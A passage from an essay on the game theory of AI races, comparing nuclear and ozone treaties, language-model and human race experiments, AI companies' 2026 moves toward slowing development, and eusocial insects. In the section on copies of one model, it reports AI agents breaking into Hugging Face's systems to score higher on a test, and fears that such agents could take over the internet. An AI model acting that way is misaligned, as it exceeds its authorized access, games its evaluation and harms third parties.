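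Nuclear arms were easier to count. New START, the last of the treaties, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Fifty hidden warheads would have enlarged an arsenal by only 3 percent and could not have prevented retaliation. This is close to what Jervis considers the best situation for cooperation, in which being cheated does little harm but a breakdown of cooperation does a lot.

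But good verification did not save New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) report that this left the United States and Russia without a shared limit on their nuclear weapons for the first time in decades, apart from a rumored handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

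The Montreal Protocol had the easiest task. Industry could develop substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating could also be detected from abroad because the banned gases drifted across borders. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

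An AI treaty would share features with all three. Satellites can spot large data centers about as well as they can spot missile silos. But a company could hide unfinished safety tests, or a way to train the same AI with a tenth of the computing power, as easily as a weapons laboratory can hide its work. A successful cheat might also gain far more than in any of the three cases.

### Minds that can read or mirror each other

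Humans inspect each other's missiles partly because they can't read each other's intentions. Another species might be able to read intentions, if its members couldn't hide their feelings or its leaders were machines whose code anyone could read. That would end most bluffing, but it alone wouldn't solve the commitment problem. Even a declining state that understands its rival perfectly may fight now rather than later, because it knows that the rival, once stronger, will have no reason to keep its promise. Readable intentions would solve this problem only if the rival could also bind its future choices, so that it kept its promise even when breaking it became advantageous.

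Computer programs can be both readable and fixed. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes a choice. In the two AI builders' prisoner's dilemma, where p = 0.2, if each submits a program that is careful when the other program is identical to it and fast otherwise, both are careful and get 6. A builder that submits any other program faces a fast rival and gets at most 4.8, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it makes cooperation possible in a single round with no outside enforcer.

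The standard objection is that the arrangement is brittle. One extra space makes two programs different, so two builders who both wanted to be careful would end up racing. Researchers later designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too, even if its code is different. But a builder must still verify, much as arms inspectors do, that the program it has read is the one that will run and that nobody will replace it.

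Rivals who think alike might both choose to be careful without needing to inspect each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that if two rivals know they reason in the same way, each can infer that the other will reach the same answer. They will therefore both be careful or both be fast, and since both prefer the first outcome, each should be careful. He called this reasoning superrationality. The usual objection is that one rival's choice does not cause the other's, so each gets more by being fast, whatever the other has decided. Hofstadter's defenders reply that neither can expect to be fast against a careful rival, because identical reasoners would not choose differently. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

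Even if Hofstadter is right, his argument works only for players who are very similar. In this game, a builder who treats its own choice as evidence about its rival's should be careful only if it thinks the chance that they will choose alike is above 84 percent. When Hofstadter put a single-round dilemma to 20 of his friends, 14 defected. Near-identical creatures might cooperate more often, and if they were also close kin, they might need contracts less.

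### Why intelligence may not be enough

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that very intelligent rivals would not be certain to find a deal. The article, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent severe harm from future technology, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis.

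One difficulty is that both sides would usually prefer any of several deals to a conflict. Suppose one AI builder is ahead and proposes that both freeze their work immediately, while its rival proposes that both stop once the rival has caught up. Each would accept either treaty rather than race, but may hold out for the one it likes better. Both can cite a reasonable principle of fairness, and greater intelligence would not necessarily help them choose between the two principles. A builder may also commit to rejecting unfair offers so that nobody can exploit it. If both do this with different principles of fairness, each may reject the other's offer.

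People from different societies seem to learn different standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which Western students' average offers were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

Rivals may also start with different beliefs about each other, so one may mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff. They could try to agree on a common standard or set of beliefs, but every choice would favor one side, so they would have to bargain over that too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

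Torges accepts that reasonable agents might deliberate until they found a standard they could all accept, but doubts that AI development will reliably produce such agents. AI builders may find it easier to agree on a treaty before anyone has a clear lead, because people have less to argue about when they can't tell which arrangement will favor them.

### Which obstacles other species would share

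In a divided civilization, no one can enforce agreements between the largest groups, whatever its members are like. Its AI builders will also usually have more than one reasonable way to share the gains from restraint, and they may disagree about which is fair. Both obstacles are general, but neither rules out restraint, since the bakers can keep their agreement without a contract and people have settled many disputes about fairness.

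Whether rival AI builders could bind themselves to be careful depends partly on the species. Patience, low enmity, similar minds and a history of kept promises would all help, but the theory doesn't determine how common these are. It also depends on how long the lead from AI lasts and how well rivals can monitor each other. These last two factors depend largely on technology, so they may be similar on many planets.

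Whatever their species, rivals may be able to police an AI treaty early in the race but not later. As long as powerful AI needs enormous amounts of computing, its builders must use a great deal of electricity and give off a great deal of heat, which rivals can detect. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics does not require an intelligent machine to be large or use much power. As methods improved, AI would become easier to hide, and rivals might have to rely on each other's promises.

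## How people, language models and AI companies behave in races

Game theory predicts what self-interested builders would do in a race, but real people may be kinder, more frightened or more spiteful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report what people did when they raced each other in an online game.

### People in a laboratory race

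Each player ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, each chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and brought a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the game had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

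But a winner could lose everything, including the prize. The risk for a winner who had been unsafe in every round was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and half that for one who had been unsafe in half the rounds.

Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, meaning they recorded them in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how they raced. But unsafe play was almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent, and people's choices in the gambling task didn't predict how they raced. People did play somewhat less safely in the 10 percent version, which Domingos and Han added later.

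The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. The table shows how many points a player can expect from a race of exactly nine rounds.

| A player's expected points | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
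| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 90 percent, taking every step unsafely is ruinous. But a player who takes only one of nine steps unsafely runs a 10 percent risk, and against a safe rival that step wins the whole prize instead of half. The temptation to be unsafe once is almost as strong at 90 percent as at 60. Teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues face a similar temptation, because a team could overtake an equal rival by cutting its safety very slightly.

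Players could see each other's last move, and they tended to match it. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. This is the strongest result, but it comes from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for it. When the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds are only about a third higher, and a difference at least that large would turn up about 6 percent of the time even if rivals had no influence.

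The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead a player had reduced their odds of taking an unsafe step by about a quarter in one analysis. In another analysis, the reduction was about a fifth, which could easily be due to chance. Across all rounds, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless, perhaps because taking unsafe steps is how players get ahead.

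The players had about 46 nationalities, so the habits of one country probably don't explain the results. But the game differs from an AI race because its risk is private. A reckless winner ruins only itself, and the loser keeps its smaller earnings however recklessly it played, whereas coming second wouldn't protect anyone from a misaligned AI. At 90 percent risk, a player whose rival was always unsafe would do best to take one safe step and lose by half a step, which would leave it with about 17 points, compared with 7 for a tie.

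It is hard to predict how people would behave if the risk were shared. They might take more care because others would suffer too, or less because their own care would no longer protect them from a reckless rival.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game. Language models are AI systems that learn by predicting text. In each race, one model played both companies. The table shows the share of unsafe steps in the first five rounds.

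| Player | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

These players all faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone can't explain the differences. Even players with similar average rates of unsafe behavior could respond differently to a rival. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as humans, but its moves were only weakly related to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what humans did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as humans did but was unsafe less than half as often. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly the strategy that maximizes the payoff for two players who act alike.

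Humans also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds. The human players showed all eleven between them, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

In some races, the models' instructions included a sentence about how much the company's executive liked risk. Changing that sentence to describe the boldest executive instead of the most cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

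It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model like that may produce a sensible-looking series of moves without weighing the risk.

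Researchers have also made language models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against some classic strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. Google's models exploited opponents that cooperated too readily. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's were the quickest to cooperate again after an opponent defected. These patterns may depend on how the game is presented, since Pham and colleagues cite studies in which models changed their choices when researchers reordered the options or described the same payoffs with a different story.

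### How alien is a language model?

These results are limited evidence of how another species would behave, because language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Amodei believes that they inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from it, and that later training mostly selects among these. The effect of the bold executive fits this view, since human writing describes both timid and reckless businessmen, and a model can imitate either.

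A language model's behavior in a race is weak evidence about whether aliens would race. A reckless model may only be copying people who race, and the developers of a careful one may have trained it to be careful. Models with much the same training can behave very differently in the same race, so it is risky to infer an alien's behavior from the payoffs alone.

Programs that have never read anything make a better comparison. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind let two simple programs learn by trial and error to collect apples in a small virtual world. Each could also fire a beam that temporarily disabled the other. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot each other when apples were scarce. They learned this without human examples, but humans had written the rules and rewarded each program only for its own apples. The experiment therefore shows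 that selfish learners become rivals under scarcity, but not how often evolution produces minds that selfish.

Copies of a single model can act unselfishly toward one another and still harm outsiders. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes them as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

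### What companies did when a rival moved

AI companies have faced a situation like the laboratory game. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but let few people use it, partly because an embarrassing mistake could have hurt the company's reputation. Anthropic has said that it finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red", and by the end of March 2023 Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots.

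The two companies had much the same staff and technology in March as in November, so OpenAI's release of ChatGPT is the most likely reason they stopped waiting. But fear of losing may not have been their only motive. ChatGPT also showed them that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and that releasing one did not cause an immediate disaster. That might have changed the mind of even a company that didn't fear its rivals.

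Companies later wrote similar responses into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not add much to the danger. Anthropic had a comparable clause. In February 2026 it went further and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Its executives argued that such a promise made little sense if competitors would continue anyway.

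These clauses are a little like copying an opponent's last move in a game, which can keep two players careful for a long time but is dangerous when they can misread each other. If one company wrongly concludes that a rival has cut its safeguards and cuts its own in reply, the rival has a real reason to do the same.

Amodei thinks companies can also copy each other's good behavior. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which means it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races to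 the front to set an example also induces its rivals to race.

### From "untenable" to a speed limit

Amodei's views changed a good deal during 2026. In January, he wrote that stopping AI, or slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic countries slowed down. He thought only a slight moderation was possible, in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to be more careful.

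By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Quartz (2026) reported that its cofounder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. In July, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace AI development. Fortune (2026) lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the other signatories.

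Then in September Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

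Amodei's estimate of the danger was the main thing that changed between January and September. The number of builders had not fallen, and the United States and China were still rivals. In the game between two builders, a higher chance of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each is willing to be careful if the other is. Amodei's new position fits the stag hunt. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

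He had also come to think that extra time would be more useful. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too simple to reveal how a dangerous one might behave. Studying them to prevent deception would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, caution helps more later than earlier, and a civilization could reasonably hurry at first and slow down later, though it would then have to stop racing when the prize looks closest.

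Other heads of AI companies have also shown support for slowing down. Axios reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer after the attack that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" and said that OpenAI had paused its own model training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. But Karpf, who doubts that the industry should regulate itself, also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, but Amodei would make the same proposal if he were sincerely frightened, so the proposal alone doesn't show his motive.

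### How much slower?

The things companies will give up are better evidence of their motives. On November 30 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law under which a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. In the meantime, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. It was also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

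Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of each measure. If every improvement to a model triggered the proposed legal wait, AI would take over all AI research about two months later. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout, the delay would be about two weeks. Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's research would continue. These figures come from a model of AI progress with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's postponement is a little too low.

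Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait four to six times as long as Anthropic has agreed to wait on its own. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, which Anthropic describes as an experiment. But it is also what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down and fears doing so alone. Critics find even the longer wait far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

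Slowing down may cost companies less than they fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been hoping for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

The American government has so far relied mainly on companies' promises. In late September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no enforcer. Amodei wants the government to be one, with the power to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company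 that built it.

It would not bind China. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei also favors talks, but he would keep restricting China's access to chips in the meantime. The two governments have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

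### Does talk of a race help to create one?

A rival explanation is that people are racing partly because they keep telling each other they are in a race. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that such talk can be harmful even if there is no race. It makes haste seem necessary and cooperation seem naive, and can lead a country to start racing because it believes another already has. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the claim that the United States and China were racing each other to superintelligence.

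The American project to build an atomic bomb shows how believing in a rival can make people hurry even when they have no serious competitor. Many of its scientists joined because they sincerely, and quite reasonably, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But by 1942 Germany had given up hope of building one in time for the war, and by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that no German bomb was near. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

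The way a game is described can also change how people play it. In one experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the "Community Game", and about one-third when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Domingos and Han told all their players that they were companies in a race, so that description may have caused some of the recklessness they saw.

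The games between two builders suggest that talk can matter by changing the builders' trust or their payoffs. If a hasty AI is 50 percent likely to cause a disaster, each builder needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will be careful before it will be careful itself. Talk of an unstoppable rival could lower that confidence from 70 percent to 60 percent, and both would then race, though neither their technology nor their wishes had changed. Talk can also increase enmity by making second place sound like ruin, which can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the builders are already in a prisoner's dilemma, kinder words won't help unless they change the payoffs.

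Katja Grace, an AI researcher, disputes that AI development is an arms race. In a 2023 article for TIME, she compared humanity to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under them all. Someone might still sprint if he thinks another person may be about to and would do it less carefully. Grace has also pointed out that people often hold back from technologies that would be useful or profitable. For example, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and no country is known to have cloned a human being. Someone who defends racing could reply that neither technology seemed likely to give its owner power over everyone else.

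Much of the argument about talk of an AI race concerns China. Anthropic has said that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and what China would do if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that whichever country builds it first will control it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* also objects to Amodei's use of the Chinese threat as a reason for Anthropic to help the United States.

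Rhetoric can't be the whole explanation, though. A company can lose customers to a faster rival however its managers describe the competition. People who talk of a race may also be trying to end it. The employees who signed the July statement described the competitive pressure on them because they wanted help resisting it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he tried to stop it and OpenAI by saying that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reprints his message.

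### What one planet can show

Suppose that before looking at Earth, we thought the share of civilizations that race was equally likely to be anything from none to all. If we then learned that one civilization, chosen at random, was racing, our best estimate of the share would rise from a half to two-thirds. But there would still be a one-in-four chance that fewer than half race.

AI companies give us more cases to study than planets do, but the cases are far from independent. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The companies have hired from each other and drawn on many of the same ideas. If they all race, the reason may be the local culture they share.

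Some features of Earth's race look like accidents of history. AI became powerful while the two strongest countries distrusted each other. If the same methods had matured in 1995, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States would have had no rival of comparable strength, though its companies might still have raced one another. Other accidents make restraint easier. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, which is why export controls can slow a whole country. A race would be much harder to control on a planet where every region could make such chips.

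Other features seem to come from the technology itself. Amodei describes the formula for powerful AI as so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He thinks the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or even once they had learned to control fire. If the formula is that simple, then on any planet with several independent groups, more than one is likely to find it. This supports the premise that there will be several builders, without relying on human nature, but it doesn't show how badly those builders would want to win.

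We can learn more from a single case when something in it changes. During 2026, the United States and China remained rivals and no authority could bind them both, yet several leading AI builders went from calling a slowdown hopeless, or ignoring the idea, to asking for one. So rivalry and the lack of a shared authority do not determine what builders want, though they may have much more influence over what builders do. Lifland estimates that the steps Anthropic has taken on its own would delay AI by days or weeks.

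A compulsory waiting period in the United States would be a useful test of why AI companies move so fast. If companies that had refused to wait 60 days on their own then complied without much resistance, they had probably been moving so fast because nobody enforced a wait. If they fought the law or found ways around it, ambition or fear of China would be a better explanation.

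## Eusocial species: cooperation within colonies, competition between them

Science fiction often depicts intelligent aliens as giant ants or bees that never quarrel among themselves. If such a species built AI, its members might have no reason to race each other. Real ants and bees live in colonies of thousands or even millions with little open conflict, so their societies are the best test of this idea.

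Biologists call a species eusocial if adults help to care for young that are not their own, at least two generations of adults live together, and some individuals breed while others breed little or not at all. All ants and termites are eusocial, as are honeybees, some wasps, a few shrimps that live inside sponges, and two species of mole-rat. Some biologists also require that individuals be locked into their roles for life, which would exclude most of the mammals that others count as eusocial.

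A eusocial colony need not have a hive mind, which is one mind spread over many bodies. Each honeybee has her own brain and knows only what she has sensed or picked up from the dances, smells and touches of other bees. The queen's scent affects the workers' behavior, but neither she nor any other bee assigns jobs. A worker that comes across a hungry larva may feed it, and the colony's order comes from thousands of such small responses. So a eusocial species could have as many separate decision-makers as ours, and whether they would race depends on what they want.

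### Why some animals raise their siblings

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could produce animals that never breed. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through their offspring. Biologists call this kin selection. The condition for it, known as Hamilton's rule, is that relatedness times benefit must exceed cost, or rB > C.

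Suppose a young termite could leave home and raise four offspring, or stay and help its parents raise five more than they could alone. It shares half its genes with each offspring and, on average, half with each full sibling. Leaving is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 and staying is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it should stay. But if its mother took a new mate for every egg, the extra siblings would share only a quarter of its genes. Staying would then be worth 1.25, so the termite should leave.

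Monogamy therefore matters a great deal. West, Fisher and colleagues report in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015) that eusociality has evolved only where offspring stayed to help their parents and the mother either mated with one male for life or reproduced asexually. The cells of a body are an even simpler case because they are clones, with a relatedness of 1.

Ants, bees and wasps are more complicated, because their females develop from fertilized eggs and their males from unfertilized ones. A father has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Two full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A female is more closely related to her full sister than to her own daughter, and biologists once thought this explained why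 so many of these species are eusocial. But her relatedness to a brother is only 0.25, so if she helps raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 0.5, the same as for a termite.

Members of many colonies are less closely related than this. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most of her daughters are half-sisters, and the average relatedness among all her daughters is only 0.3.

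### Cheats and police

Few honeybee workers breed, and kinship alone can't explain why. A worker can lay unfertilized eggs, which become sons, and she is more closely related to her own son than to any other male in the colony. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nothing stopped them.

Suppose a large colony has L workers that lay eggs and W that work instead, and nearly all its males are workers' sons. If a worker's own son has a value of 1 to her, a sister or an average male in the colony has a value of r, the relatedness among workers. A worker who switches to laying eggs replaces some of the average males with her own sons, for a gain of (1 − r)/L. But the colony loses her labor and raises fewer queens and males, for a loss to her of 2r/W. The gain equals the loss when the share of workers laying eggs is (1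 − r)/(1 + r).

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness to a sister | To a sister's son | To a brother | Workers that should lay eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 54% |

By this calculation, about half of all honeybee workers should be laying eggs. In a colony with a queen, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 actually reproduce. The main reason is that workers police each other by eating the eggs other workers lay, usually within hours, so laying is wasted effort. When a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, the policing stops and about 40 percent of the workers start to lay.

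Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe a comparison of ten species. In colonies that had lost their queen, fewer workers laid eggs in the species with closer kinship, as Hamilton's rule predicts. But in colonies with a queen, the species with closer kinship had more workers laying eggs. The relatedness values in the table may explain this difference. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers, so she has less reason to destroy her sisters' eggs. A honeybee worker is more closely related to her brothers, so she gains by destroying her sisters' eggs.

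Kinship isn't the only reason workers police each other. Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller surveyed 50 species and found that queens produced most of the males however closely the workers were related. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of their work, another reason may be efficiency, since a worker that lays eggs does less for the colony. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later analysis of more than 100 species in which kinship affected policing but left much of the variation unexplained.

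Larvae also compete to become queens. Honeybee workers prevent this by controlling the larvae's food, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, workers seal each larva into a cell with enough food to become either a queen or a worker. Up to 20 percent of the females become queens, though a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus queens.

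Honeybees enforce cooperation without a government, since any worker can destroy an egg laid by another worker. Intelligent bees might likewise stop a nestmate's reckless AI project, because it would threaten them all. They would have to recognize the project as reckless, however, and honeybees sometimes fail to recognize workers' eggs. Some workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, enter the colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that the host workers don't destroy, perhaps because the eggs smell like a queen's. The invaders multiply and do little work, and the host colony eventually collapses.

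### Where the peace ends

Members of different colonies are usually much less cooperative. Each ant colony has its own blend of odors, and a worker avoids or attacks ants whose odor doesn't match. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, compares this to an immune system, which tolerates the body's own cells and destroys foreign ones.

War between colonies is common but not inevitable. *Haplorchis pumilio*, a parasitic flatworm, forms colonies of clones inside its host, with a caste of sterile soldiers. The soldiers attack flatworms of other species but not other colonies of their own. The main threat to a colony seems to be another species taking over the host. Colonies of an intelligent eusocial species might also leave each other alone if they had spent most of their history fighting other enemies, but the species would probably have defeated those enemies long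 before it could build AI.

The Argentine ant is a harder case, because its colonies can be as large as countries. Ships and other transport have carried it from South America to much of the world. In *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected ants from 33 places along 6,000 kilometers of European coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. They put pairs of workers from different places in a small vial for ten minutes and watched them.

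Most pairs showed no hostility, even when the two ants came from opposite ends of the coast, and they inspected each other with their antennae no more often than nestmates did. But ants from three places in eastern Spain, which were peaceful among themselves, fought all the others. A worker died in 235 of the 241 trials that brought the two groups together. The researchers had found two supercolonies, huge networks of nests whose members treat each other as one colony. The division remained 18 months later, when every ant in the trials had hatched in the laboratory and lived in the same conditions.

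The larger supercolony also extends beyond Europe. Moffett reports that it occupies about 1,000 kilometers of California and parts of Australia, New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan. An ant carried from one of these regions to another joins the local workforce after at most a brief inspection. Near San Diego, however, the supercolony borders three others, along fronts that are a few centimeters wide and kilometers long. More than a million ants die every month on just one of these fronts.

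Neighboring colonies may live in the same habitat and eat the same food. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, the ants at their border are more aggressive than ants from distant places that have never met the other colony, because earlier fights make them readier to fight again.

### Peace without kinship

Close kinship can't explain the peace inside a supercolony. Each nest has many queens, and ants move freely between nests, so two workers from the same nest are no more closely related than two chosen at random from the supercolony. Moffett calls such groups anonymous societies, because members accept anyone who carries the right sign, in this case a shared odor, and don't need to know each other individually. Chimpanzees and elephants must know each other individually, which seems to limit their societies to about 100 members. Modern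 humans can live among millions of strangers, and Moffett counts our societies as anonymous too.

This is encouraging because it means peace can spread over a huge area without a government, a hive mind or close family ties. If one supercolony of intelligent ants covered a planet, its AI builders might have no enemies to race against.

But ants that never fight each other may still not act together. Moffett describes a dispute with the biologist Deborah Gordon, who denies that Argentine ants have any functioning supercolony. She and her colleagues found that the ants mostly share food within clusters of neighboring nests, and regard each cluster as a colony. Moffett replies that ants from different clusters still accept each other as members of one society. Similarly, two AI builders in a supercolony might want each other to succeed, but one might not know that the other had found a serious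 flaw in their shared design.

Many biologists also doubt that supercolonies can last. Workers in a supercolony raise young that are hardly more related to them than any other young there, so kin selection does little to keep workers useful. A selfish mutation that produced more queens and fewer workers could spread from nest to nest until too few ants were working. Helanterä, in *Supercolonies of ants* (2022), calls the persistence of supercolonies "enigmatic".

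Competition between supercolonies may preserve them. *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) found supercolonies in the ant's homeland too. Relatedness between nestmates was again close to zero, but these supercolonies were only 25 to 500 meters across. If a selfish mutation weakens one of them, its neighbors can wipe it out before the mutation spreads further. Such replacement seems to be common. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) compared supercolonies sampled in 1999 and 2005 and found that about a third were replaced each year.

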